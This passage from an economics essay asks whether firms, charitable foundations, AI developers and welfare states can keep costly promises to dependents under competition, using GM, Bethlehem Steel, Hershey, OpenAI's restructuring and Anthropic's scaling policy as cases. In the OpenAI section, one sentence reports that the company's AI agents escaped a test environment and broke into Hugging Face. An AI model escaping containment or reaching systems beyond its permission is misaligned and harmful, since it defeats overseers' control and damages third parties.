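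A modest fixed bill did Arden limited harm in the growth equations because Arden kept growing, but a shrinking firm has to pay the same bill out of dwindling resources.

### General Motors

General Motors' (GM) *Annual Report* for 2007 lists 479,000 American retirees. GM then had about 110,000 American employees, so there were more than four retirees for each. Two years earlier, the Los Angeles Times (2005) had put the ratio at 2.5, though it may have counted differently. GM's North American workforce shrank by a fifth in those two years, and some of the workers who left joined the retirees the company supported. *Comparing Automotive and Steel Industry Legacy Cost Issues* (Congressional Research Service, 2006) reports that GM offered workers with thirty years' service $35,000 to retire on a full pension with medical cover.

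GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, estimated that benefits for workers and retirees cost the company $1,500 a vehicle, compared with about $300 at Toyota. The $1,200 gap was as large as Honda's profit on a vehicle sold in North America. These figures include the medical bills of current workers, so they overstate the cost of retirees, but retirees account for much of the difference. GM spent nearly $3.3 billion on health care for 432,000 retirees in 2006, or about $7,600 each, according to ProgramBusiness' *The Cost of Health Care A Critical Issue for Auto Makers*. All the foreign carmakers with American factories together spent $23 million.

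GM and Toyota can be compared fairly directly because they made similar vehicles in similar ways. Even so, benefits accounted for only about half of American carmakers' cost disadvantage. The Los Angeles Times reported that their costs were around $2,500 a vehicle higher than their Asian competitors' once all other overheads were included.

GM tried to reduce its benefit costs in several ways. In 1999 it turned its parts factories into a separate company, Delphi, but promised to guarantee the benefits of the workers who moved. Delphi went bankrupt in 2005, and GM set aside $5.5 billion to honour that promise. The same year, GM and the United Auto Workers union agreed that workers and retirees would pay more of their own medical costs, up to about $750 a year each, which would save GM roughly $1 billion a year. The Congressional Research Service reports that 61% of current workers voted for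 the deal. These workers gave up a pay rise under it, but they were also voting on retirees' benefits. Retirees relied on the courts for protection, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan notified them of a class action over their rights.

In 2007 GM and the union agreed on a more drastic change, in which an independent trust would take over the union retirees' medical bills. GM owed its workers and retirees $60 billion in benefits other than pensions, mostly health care, and had been paying for these benefits out of each year's cash. Under the deal, it would pay the trust more than $25 billion fairly soon, another $5.6 billion at once or by 2020, and up to nineteen further payments of $165 million. The Associated Press reported in *GM* that these payments, up to $33.7 billion in total, would remove about $46.7 billion of obligations from GM's books.

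The General Motors (2008) settlement with the union fixed and capped GM's payments and made the trust solely responsible for the benefits. In effect, GM was paying into the kind of fund that the growth equations treat as equivalent to fixed upkeep. The deal also shifted risk from GM to the retirees, who would lose if medical costs rose faster than the trust's investments.

The trust could not relieve GM before 2010, and GM ran out of money first. It lost $30.9 billion in 2008, or $16.8 billion after adjusting for special items, according to The Auto Channel's *GM Reports Preliminary Fourth Quarter and Calendar Year 2008 Financial Results* (2009). American car sales per person had fallen to their lowest level in half a century. The US Treasury lent GM money on condition that it try to use shares instead of cash to pay at least half of what it still owed the trust, according to General Motors'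 *2009–2014 Restructuring Plan* (2009). The loan terms, reproduced in a Chicago Fed presentation (2010), also called for GM to bring its work rules into line with those at the American plants of Nissan, Toyota or Honda.

GM filed for bankruptcy in June 2009. In July a new company bought the parts worth keeping. The old company renamed itself Motors Liquidation Company, according to a later General Motors filing. The new GM kept the American pension plans, and the health trust became one of its shareholders. Torque News reported that when the union negotiated its next contract two years later, about 400,000 retirees recovered none of the benefits they had lost.

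GM spent $4.6 billion on health care for its US workers and retirees in 2007. Had it spent nothing on this in 2008, it would still have lost about $12 billion on the adjusted measure, so it would be wrong to conclude that the retirees bankrupted the company. GM had too many brands and dealers, and it relied heavily on large pickup trucks just as petrol was becoming expensive. These trucks made up more than 21% of its North American sales in 2007, against 14% for the industry.

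But a decade of retiree medical bills at the 2006 rate adds up to $33 billion, more than the $30 billion GM thought it might need from the federal government by 2011 if sales stayed very low. Without retirees to support, GM could have entered the crisis with that money saved, provided it had not spent it on dividends or higher wages. Supporting retirees may also have been partly responsible for GM's weak products. GM complained that paying for pensions left it less cash to invest, which is plausible, although it also had a motive to say so while it was asking retirees to accept less.

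Ford had the same union as General Motors and spent nearly $1.8 billion on retirees' health care in 2006, yet it avoided bankruptcy after borrowing heavily before credit became scarce. Chrysler spent $1.6 billion and went bankrupt. The burden made all three companies more fragile, but other factors determined which of them failed.

### Bethlehem Steel

Bethlehem Steel was once the eighth-largest company in the United States by *Fortune*'s ranking. CNNMoney (2004) reports that it lost money in fifteen of the years from 1977 onwards, and that its accounts understated these losses. As was common in the United States, the accounts understated the cost of pensions and left out nearly all of the cost of the health care it had promised. Managers and union negotiators could therefore agree to benefits without having to consider their full cost.

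Bethlehem Steel filed for bankruptcy in October 2001, owing about $3 billion for retirees' health care. Its annual revenue had fallen by $1.3 billion since 1998 because of imports and weak demand, according to CNNMoney's *Bethlehem Steel in Chapter 11* (2001). A company filing shows that it lost $1.27 billion in the first half of 2001 and another $236 million in the first half of 2002. Its chief executive, Robert Miller, said the company had six retirees for every active employee. Recycling Today quotes him as seeing "no way to support these obligations beyond the next year".

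The pattern was the same across the older steelmakers. Bethlehem, LTV and National Steel together had about 200,000 retirees and 30,000 workers. The steelworkers' union calculated that retirees cost the big traditional producers $65 a ton, or 14% of the price of steel. The union wanted government help with those costs, so its estimate may be high.

Their strongest domestic rivals were minimills such as Nucor, which had young workforces and few retirees. But minimills also melted scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from ore, so their success came partly from different technology. Having few retirees also did not guarantee success. Cooney describes Birmingham Steel, a minimill company, as financially troubled.

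International Steel Group bought Bethlehem's assets, mainly six plants, and kept the plants running. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that ending the retirees' health and life insurance was seen as essential to the sale. A bankruptcy court agreed to end the health cover, and about 95,000 people lost it on 1 April 2003, according to PHC4, a Pennsylvania agency that collects health-care data. Bankruptcy thus combined elimination with abandonment, because the firm that had made the promise disappeared and its plants went to an owner that had promised those people nothing. A state's assets are harder to separate from its people, because a conqueror who takes Arden's factories also finds 100 million people living next to them.

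Supporters of the older steelmakers proposed making everyone share the cost of retirees' pensions and health care. Their bill in Congress would have put a surcharge on every ton of steel sold in the United States, domestic or imported. The minimills' trade association called the bill a bailout. It did not object to helping retirees, but it opposed any help that might keep struggling competitors open. The bill had 228 co-sponsors, more than half of the House, yet its supporters could not get a majority to sign the petition that would have forced a vote. Carlsmith's distinction predicts the minimills' opposition, because they gained from their rivals' handicap and had no reason to help remove it.

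### Promises with money behind them

GM and Bethlehem each promised the same people both pensions and retiree health care, so the two promises can be compared within a single firm. American law requires companies to build up a fund for the pensions they promise and to insure them with the federal Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), but retiree health care has no such guarantee.

| Promise | What paid for it | What became of it |
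|---|---|---|
| Bethlehem pensions | A fund with less than half the money needed, and federal insurance | PBGC pays them up to a legal limit |
| Bethlehem retiree health care | The company's earnings | Ended in April 2003 |
| LTV retiree health care | A trust set up during bankruptcy | Ran out of money in March 2002 |
| GM pensions in the United States | A fund that was full at the end of 2007 | The new GM took them over |
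| GM union retirees' health care | The company's cash, then an independent trust | Continued with reduced benefits |

The promises with the most money behind them held up best. Legally separating a fund from the company did little on its own, since LTV's trust was as separate as GM's and lasted about a year. A fully funded plan can also fall short later. GM's pension fund was heavily invested in shares, and after the 2008 crash the company expected it might have to contribute more from 2013.

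Bethlehem Steel's pension plan was short by $4.3 billion, or 55%, the Associated Press reported in *Government to take control of pension plan*. PBGC's *Pension Plan of Bethlehem Steel Corporation* records that the plan, which had 92,182 members, ended on 18 December 2002 and that PBGC, the federal pension insurer, became its trustee the following April. PBGC does not pay every promised pension in full. For plans that ended in 2002, it guaranteed at most $42,954 a year to someone retiring at 65, according to its *Federal Pension Insurer Moves to Protect Benefits of 35,000 at National Steel*.

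The insurer also had to protect itself. PLANSPONSOR's *PBGC Puts a Wrench in Bethlehem, International Steel Merger* reports that Bethlehem wanted it to wait before ending the plan, but the insurer refused because delay would have added $500 million to $1 billion in claims. Miller replied that ending the plan early damaged the company's creditors.

Insurance works best when members fail rarely and one at a time, but steelmakers failed together. They accounted for over 40% of all claims on the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), the US pension insurer, while employing 2% of the workers it covered. Ten companies accounted for more than half of the $11 billion in claims from 1975 to 2002, by a PBGC count that leaves out Bethlehem and National Steel. In a single year the PBGC went from a surplus of $7.7 billion to a deficit of $3.6 billion, according to its annual figures, and by 2005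 the deficit was about $23 billion. It later returned to surplus, so the arrangement survived. Britain set up a similar insurer, the Pension Protection Fund, in 2005. It can charge a levy on the pension schemes it covers. It generally pays full pensions to members who had already reached pension age and starts the others at 90% of what they were due.

AI could cause many such failures at once if new companies with no former workers took business from old ones in every industry. The insurer would then need money from the new companies, but companies that have never offered an insured pension pay nothing into the scheme, so it would have to become something like a tax on all firms. As the American union pointed out, foreign steelmakers already benefited from such an arrangement because their governments paid for health care, and new and old firms in those countries shared the cost.

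### Charters built into ownership

A company can also support dependents if it is controlled by a trust that serves them. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey set up a trust for a school for children from low-income families. Under its 1909 deed, the trust's duty is to the school, not to the chocolate company's shareholders, according to Fortune (2016). In 2002 the trust held 31% of the company's ordinary shares and 77% of the votes, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*. The school had nearly 1,300 pupils, who had no role in making the chocolate.

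This kind of support puts the company at little disadvantage, because it comes out of profits that would otherwise go to different shareholders. If Hershey and a rival both pay out 40% of their profits, they have the same share left to invest, whether the dividends go to orphans or to a hedge fund. In the growth models, Arden's spending on pensions was likewise offset by Brack's spending on palaces. Dividends also shrink in a bad year, whereas GM's medical bills did not. But this means the children bear the risk, because their support is secure only while the company makes money or the trust owns something else.

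The trustees worried about that, and in July 2002 they put the company up for sale. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion, and Nestlé and Cadbury together offered about $10.2 billion. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a court to block the sale, arguing that it could devastate the town of Hershey, where about 6,200 people worked for the company. The judge issued a temporary injunction, and the trustees then voted 10 to 7 to abandon the sale.

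The Hershey trustees gave financial reasons for deciding not to sell. Lawrence Journal-World's *Hershey trust decides sale not so sweet* reports that Wrigley's offer was partly in its own shares, which would not have spread the risk enough, and that the other bid was too low. The injunction was only "in the back of people's minds". The judge nevertheless ordered the trust to warn the attorney general before any future attempt to sell. Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* quotes his opinion that the trustees were "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve".

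The blocked sale would have exchanged the school's chocolate shares for cash and a wider range of investments without ending its income. That might have suited the children better, so the case is not a clear example of a charter protecting dependents from market pressure. The attorney general, who was running for governor that year, was chiefly defending the town. The Herald-Standard reported at the time on a proposal in the state legislature that would have let trustees weigh the community's interests as well as the value of the trust. Oversight by an outside official made the arrangement harder to change, but that official had interests besides the children's.

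In 2016 the trust still had more than two-thirds of its investments in Hershey, and the Harvard law professor Robert Sitkoff told Fortune (2016) that it was exposing money for needy children to "needless risk". The investment had done well until then. The trust had $5.9 billion in 2002 and, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, $12.1 billion in 2016. The state had also investigated the trust's governance and its trustees' pay and perks several times.

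The trust was generous but supported few people. In 2002 it had about $4.5 million for each pupil. To endow its charter in the same way, Arden would need €25 trillion in assets earning 4% a year, which is equal to fifteen months of its output. A country might conceivably accumulate that much, especially if it started before its people became dependents.

### Danish foundations

Hershey is only one company, and people remember it because it lasted. Denmark offers a larger group. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, it has more than 1,300 industrial foundations, and about 400 of them matter economically because they own companies. These 400 include the owners of the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. An industrial foundation has no owners, so nobody can sell it for a profit.

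*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) compared the accounts of companies among the 300 largest in Denmark between 1982 and 1992. Those owned by foundations performed slightly better than those with private or dispersed owners. Thomsen called this surprising, since economists would expect trouble from owners who neither maximise profit nor spread their risk. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) used Danish data to show that foundations keep their companies for a long time, and found that these companies had less debt and higher survival rates than others. They look like the opposite of Dutta and Radner's firms, whose owners withdrew too much for the firms to survive a run of losses.

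Part of the advantage may come from how these companies were chosen. A founder is more likely to leave a successful company to a foundation than a failing one, and a list of the largest companies omits those that stayed small or closed. Foundations also rarely sell, so their companies seldom disappear into a competitor, whereas an ordinary firm that a rival buys may be counted as not surviving even though its factories and staff carry on. Caution can also help a firm survive while slowing its growth, so it could avoid elimination and still face dilution. Thomsen's accounting results are some evidence that the loss of growth is not large.

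The bigger limitation is that few of these foundations bear anything like GM's cost of supporting people it no longer needed. Some have charitable aims and others support the founder's family, but Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* notes that in practice the business purpose usually dominates. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, written by one of the researchers, describes a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings while staying financially competitive. But those ratings reward many things besides looking after people the firm no longer needs. The Danish evidence therefore supports the claim that a company can lock in its purpose for generations and still compete, but it is much weaker evidence of how costly that purpose can be.

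### Loyal staff and customers

The economist Robert Frank argued in a 1996 essay, *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?*, that good conduct can pay for itself. In what he calls a one-shot dilemma, two parties who will not meet again would both gain from dealing honestly, but each can gain more by cheating. A person known to be honest even in that situation has solved what Frank calls a commitment problem, because others will offer that person deals they would refuse to people they trust less.

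Such a commitment can benefit a firm. Managers and owners can trust each other. Good people apply for jobs and accept lower pay because they like what the firm stands for. Customers are loyal, and suppliers don't need a contract for every contingency. If these gains cover the expense, the firm isn't giving up any profit. That bears on whether firms that do give up profit for society's sake can keep doing so under competition, a question Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor (2008) pose in *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*.

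Some evidence supports the part about staff. *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive Competition* examines companies that match their employees' gifts to charity, and finds that they have higher labour productivity and appear more often on a list of the hundred best employers. Having managers who are hard to dismiss does not fully explain the link, but productive companies may simply have more money for such schemes. Matching donations also costs much less than supporting a retired workforce.

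A firm that supports dependents can save money if its workers accept lower pay because they approve, but most of that saving would disappear if AI did the work. Suppose a firm with revenue of 100 spends 5 on dependents and 60 on wages. If its workers accept 5% less pay, it saves 3, and if customers pay 2% more, it gains another 2, so the support costs it nothing overall. If machines then replace most of the workers and wages fall to 5, the same 5% pay cut saves only 0.25. Even if customers still pay 2% more, the firm is 2.75 short.

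Workers help enforce promises to retirees because they expect to retire themselves. A company that breaks its promises to pensioners will find it harder to recruit. This protection was limited at GM, where current workers voted for a deal that raised retirees' medical costs, but it gave retirees allies with some power to strike. An automated firm would have no workers who expected to depend on it later, so the people it supported would have to rely on courts, funds or shares.

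Customers and business partners would remain. Customers with money of their own could reward the firm for its charter, as buyers did in the Swiss experiments. The dependents could buy from the firm too, but if the firm had given them the money, their purchases would return only part of what it had spent.

On Frank's reasoning, a charter might give business partners stronger proof of good faith than the reputation Brack could build among its allies. A firm that keeps paying people who cannot punish it for stopping has shown that it keeps promises even when breaking them would be profitable. Suppliers might offer such a firm better terms. They would value this proof less if they could inspect the instructions of the firm's machines, as Millidge expects AI systems to do with one another, because they could then check how the firm would treat them instead of inferring it from how it treated its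 pensioners.

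## Charters of AI companies under competition

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each made public promises that went further than the law required, and then loosened them while competing with other AI developers. Neither has promised to support people who cannot find work. Their promises concern how safely they build AI and who gets the profits, so they only loosely resemble Arden's charter. But both companies are trying to build the technology that would create Arden's dependents, and both have explained in writing why they changed course.

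### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 Charter, it stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to use any influence it had over AGI for the benefit of all. Because it worried that a late race to AGI would leave no time for safety precautions, it also promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

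A company that kept this promise might disappear as a competitor and still achieve what its founders wanted. Arden could do the same by merging with a stronger neighbour that had an equally good charter. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is close enough and has good enough values, so it can easily conclude that none qualifies.

The clause has become less prominent. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, his new set of principles for OpenAI. He wrote only that the company expects it will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift of focus towards economic and social questions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the Charter is still on the company's website with the clause intact, and has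 asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the clause.

### The cap on investors' returns

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, more than donors would give. It set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Everything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”* reports that Altman described the cap in 2021 as "single digits now".

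A cap on investors' returns reduces their payout only if the company succeeds enormously, but it can deter them from investing at all. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance of getting back fifty times the stake and a 90% chance of losing it all. The average return is five times the stake without a cap, but only 0.8 times the stake if returns are capped at eight times. The investor would do better to back an uncapped rival with the same odds.

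OpenAI gave much the same explanation for wanting to change its structure. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, but by the end of 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI (2024) wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity". In a letter published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the cap on profits had made sense when a single AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world of "many great AGI companies". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that easier fundraising could decide whether a company drives technological change or is "just one of the companies doing so", according to *Writeup of OpenAI Forum event with Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam* (2025).

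Critics infer a different motive. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that OpenAI created its commercial arm to finance its mission and then turned commercial success into an end in itself. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a company that wanted more money for its owners would also say that it needed to attract investors. The cap did not deter all investors, since OpenAI's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to a reported $340 billion in early 2025, while the cap was still in force. But between those dates OpenAI announced that it planned to switch to ordinary shares, so some investors may have been paying for a company without a cap.

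### What replaced the cap

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. Every shareholder now has ordinary stock, with no cap on returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

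| | 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | A stake reportedly worth $30 billion | 26% of the equity, plus the warrant |
| Nonprofit's control | Over the whole business | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
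| Promise to assist a safer rival | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |

Whether the nonprofit gained from giving up the cap depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The company has not published all its caps, so suppose that they allowed investors $1 trillion in total, and ignore the nonprofit's old 2% and the new warrant. If OpenAI eventually pays out $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $260 billion under the new structure, compared with nothing under the old one. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. The new structure is better for the nonprofit as long as the total stays below about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit therefore gets more if OpenAI has ordinary success, but less if it builds AGI, when people might need the money most.

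Even the larger stake would provide very little income per person. Not For Private Gain valued it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. A 4% return would yield $8 billion a year, or about a dollar a year for each person on Earth, which is roughly a thousandth of the World Bank's extreme poverty line. The foundation has not promised anyone an income. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced that the foundation's first $25 billion would go to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI.

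### Two attorneys general

OpenAI's first restructuring proposal would have left its nonprofit with no say in safety, and state officials pushed the company to change it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes how Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, negotiated for months and set conditions for letting the restructuring go ahead.

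OpenAI's nonprofit kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of mission or control. Neither side can end the agreement alone, whereas Arden's parliament could repeal its guarantee in one vote.

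The nonprofit's control of OpenAI has weak points. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the nonprofit's board except the head of the safety committee also sat on the company's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Fortune (2026) reported that early versions of the mission in OpenAI's filings promised to help build safe AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but that the present version does not explicitly mention safety. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune he thinks this omission will make the boards hard to hold accountable.

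There is some evidence that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a 2026 trial that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had known about earlier escapes, or that it had any staff of its own. OpenAI then slowed its training and promised new safeguards, although it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. The company has until late October 2026 to move a second director off its board, and by September it had not named that director.

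### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it described a further safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers, or take them away, without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic made its best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each one required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the precautions for the next level in place before its models reached it. The pledge applied regardless of what other companies did, although Anthropic had reserved the right to loosen its commitments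 if rivals went ahead without similar ones.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the company's pledge to pause conditional on having a significant lead over its competitors. The July 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and its changelog lists four further revisions since February.

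Anthropic's stated reason for the change is close to the selection argument. The company argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's headline presented the change as a way to avoid slowing development, which suggests a more commercial motive. Both readings attribute the change to competition, but they differ on whether Anthropic was trying to protect the public or its own position.

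In effect, the new condition requires a firm to keep its promise only if it can do so without falling behind its rivals. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival can pause for four months and still lead. If it is only one month ahead, the same pause would leave it three months behind, and version 3.0 does not require it to pause. But every developer is most tempted to skip precautions when the race is close. Anthropic judges its own lead, and any of its rivals could use the same argument to justify carrying on.

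This reasoning applies only partly to upkeep. A pause may achieve little if a less careful company builds the same dangerous system a month later, but feeding someone helps that person whatever rivals do. Arden could still argue that upkeep would weaken it until Brack took over, but not that its payments were pointless in the meantime.

OpenAI and Anthropic are only two companies, and both are young. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted less than two and a half years in its original form, and OpenAI's new structure is less than a year old. Both are still among the leading AI developers, so their promises did not put them out of competition, but they may have kept their position partly by loosening the promises that would have held them back most. Their records are evidence that they partly abandoned their commitments under competition. Neither company has dependents, so these records cannot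 show how a company would treat millions of them.

### A pledge that costs nothing until success

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a binding pledge to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous compared with the world economy. The pledge is meant to cost a company little while it competes with rivals. A company could sign early, when it has little chance of ever owing anything, and gain goodwill from employees, governments and the public. The paper's illustrative schedule applies higher rates to higher bands of profit, as income tax does.

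| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Assuming a round $100 trillion for world output, a company with a yearly profit of $100 billion owes nothing. A company with a yearly profit of $3 trillion owes 1% of $900 billion plus 20% of $2 trillion, for a total of $409 billion, or about 14% of its profit.

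That would still fall well short of supporting everyone. Providing the whole world with the World Bank's extreme-poverty minimum would take 5.1% of world output, and a single signatory would owe that much only if its profits reached nearly 17% of world output. If output per person grew tenfold and the minimum stayed fixed, profits of 3.5% of world output would be enough. The pledge would therefore become more useful in the kind of boom that might make people dependent on others for support.

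The clause delays payment until after a company succeeds, as Shulman's Eudaimonians delay spending on welfare until the galaxies are settled. But success may not end the competition. Suppose two companies each earn 5% of world output and only one has signed. The signatory gives away about 16% of its profit every year, while its rival can reinvest everything. The pledge then has the same effect as proportional upkeep, and the signatory keeps falling behind unless the rival also signs or the rival's owners consume as much as the signatory gives away. Investors can foresee this, so the clause could deter some of them from the start, as OpenAI's cap could.

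Enforcement is the most common worry. A signatory could move its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed, or reinvest so heavily that it never reported a large profit. A company earning several per cent of world output might be powerful enough to ignore a court ruling against it or get the law changed. A signatory could also renegotiate the pledge before any money was due. OpenAI abolished its profit cap before it had made the profits it was supposed to share under the cap.

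A company would find it harder to drop its pledge early if it needed a public official's consent, as OpenAI does to end its agreement with California. Giving a foundation shares at the start would guard against the accounting tricks better than a pledge would, because shares gain value when a company reinvests its profits. But neither measure would help much against a company that no longer had to obey the courts.

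## Welfare states under economic and military competition

Unlike a company, a state can tax people to pay for its promises. European states already do this on about the scale of Arden's guarantee. Social benefits in the European Union came to €4,925 billion in 2024, or roughly €11,000 per inhabitant, according to EUbusiness' *Finland, France and Austria spend most on social benefits in the EU* (2025). Finland spent the largest share of its output, at 32.5%. OECD's *Social spending* puts Austria, Finland and France at just over 30% in 2024, and Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico and Türkiye at 15% or less. Arden pays only 5%, so if upkeep on that scale were dangerous, Finland's much higher spending should have put it in serious trouble.

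In *The Competition State*, Genschel and Seelkopf (2015) argue that no rigorous empirical work supports some writers' claims that the world economy forces states to compete for mobile capital, that low spending and freer markets are the only good response, and that the welfare state will therefore wither away. Economists do, however, have a careful theory of how competition for capital affects taxes.

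### Why each government taxes capital too little

Arthur Pigou argued that governments provide less when they have to use taxes that distort people's behaviour. Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, applied this argument to local governments competing for capital. The same reasoning holds for countries.

In their model, many identical communities share a fixed stock of capital, which moves to wherever it earns the most after tax. Land cannot move. Each government pays for public services with a tax on the capital inside its borders and, if the rules allow, with a *head tax*, which takes the same sum from every resident. Each government is too small to affect what investors can earn elsewhere, and it assumes that other governments will not change their taxes in response to its own.

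Let K be the community's capital, T the tax on each unit of it, and φ the amount of capital the government expects to lose for each unit it adds to T. If it cannot raise the head tax any further, it stops adding services when the last euro's worth is worth this many euros to residents:

1 / (1 − Tφ/K)

If no capital would leave, φ is zero and the government stops spending when residents value another euro of services at exactly one euro, which is efficient. If some would leave, it stops while that value is still above one euro, so residents go without services that they value at more than they cost to produce.

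For example, a country with €1,000 billion of capital raises €20 billion from a 2% tax on it. Its government expects a 3% tax to drive out a tenth of the capital, so revenue would rise by only €7 billion, to €27 billion. Firms would still have to pay investors the going return on top of the higher tax, which would leave less for rent, and landowners would lose €9.5 billion. Each extra euro of services would therefore cost residents about €1.36 on average. The first extra euro would cost €1.25, which is the figure the formula gives.

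If every country raised its tax to 3% at once, investors would gain nothing by moving their capital. Each government would gain the full €10 billion, investors would bear the tax, and an extra euro of services would cost exactly one euro. Every country might prefer this, but each fears losing capital if it raises its tax first.

A government can fund services with a head tax without driving capital abroad, because nobody can avoid the tax by moving a machine. Zodrow and Mieszkowski proved that the less a government may raise this way, the fewer services its residents get. Governments also provide too few services to firms, such as roads, if a tax on capital has to pay for all of them.

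The countries in this model are all alike and underprovide together, so none is destroyed or outgrown. The model therefore describes partial abandonment, in which every charter is less generous than its government would like. Arden is in a worse position, because capital it drives out could actually move to Brack. But Brack can attract that capital only by taxing less, and so far it has spent the trillion it saves on data centres and missiles. If Brack's government buys these, it needs as much tax revenue as Arden does. To tax less than Arden, it would have to return the savings to investors, who might consume them instead of adding to Brack's strength.

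### Lower tax rates, higher spending

Governments have cut taxes on company profits, much as the theory predicts. The average rate in OECD countries fell from about 32% in 2000 to about 24% in the early 2020s. Britain's main rate fell from 52% at the start of the 1980s to 19% by 2017, then rose to 25% in 2023. Competition for investment is a common explanation for the cuts, and governments designed the global minimum tax to limit that competition.

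Meanwhile, the OECD found that public social spending in 17 countries with long records grew from 7.9% of output in 1960 to 17.9% in 2000, while most rich countries lifted their controls on moving capital abroad. Across all current OECD members, it averaged 20% of output in 2019, rose to 23% in the first year of the pandemic and fell to an estimated 20.5% in 2022.

These figures count against the prediction that the welfare state will wither away. They do not refute Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, because spending might have risen even more if capital had been unable to move. Governments kept funding welfare by relying on taxes on people, who move less readily than capital. Payroll contributions and value-added tax, a tax on what people buy, work a little like the head tax in the model. Taxes on profits also still provide about 12% of tax revenue, up from about 9% in 1965, partly because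 governments closed exemptions as they cut rates.

The contrast in social spending between Europe and the United States is also weaker than it looks. Denmark recovers much of what it pays out by taxing benefits and the things people buy with them. The net effect of its tax system was worth 7.1% of output in 2021. In the United States, private social spending, mainly on health insurance and pensions, came to 12.8% of output that year. After counting private spending and taxes, the OECD found that the United States had the highest social spending of any member, although the pandemic made 2021 an unusual year. The United States, the largest economy in the OECD, is therefore a poor example of a rival unconstrained by social spending.

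Trade does not seem to drive out social protection either. In 1998 the economist Dani Rodrik found that, across more than a hundred rich and poor countries, those that trade more tend to have bigger governments. The pattern was strongest where the prices of imports and exports were most volatile. Rodrik concluded that people exposed to shocks from abroad want insurance, which public spending gives them. In the same year, Alberto Alesina and Romain Wacziarg proposed a simpler explanation. Small countries trade more because they cannot make everything themselves, and their governments are bigger relative to the economy because a parliament or a diplomatic service costs nearly as much for five million people as for fifty million.

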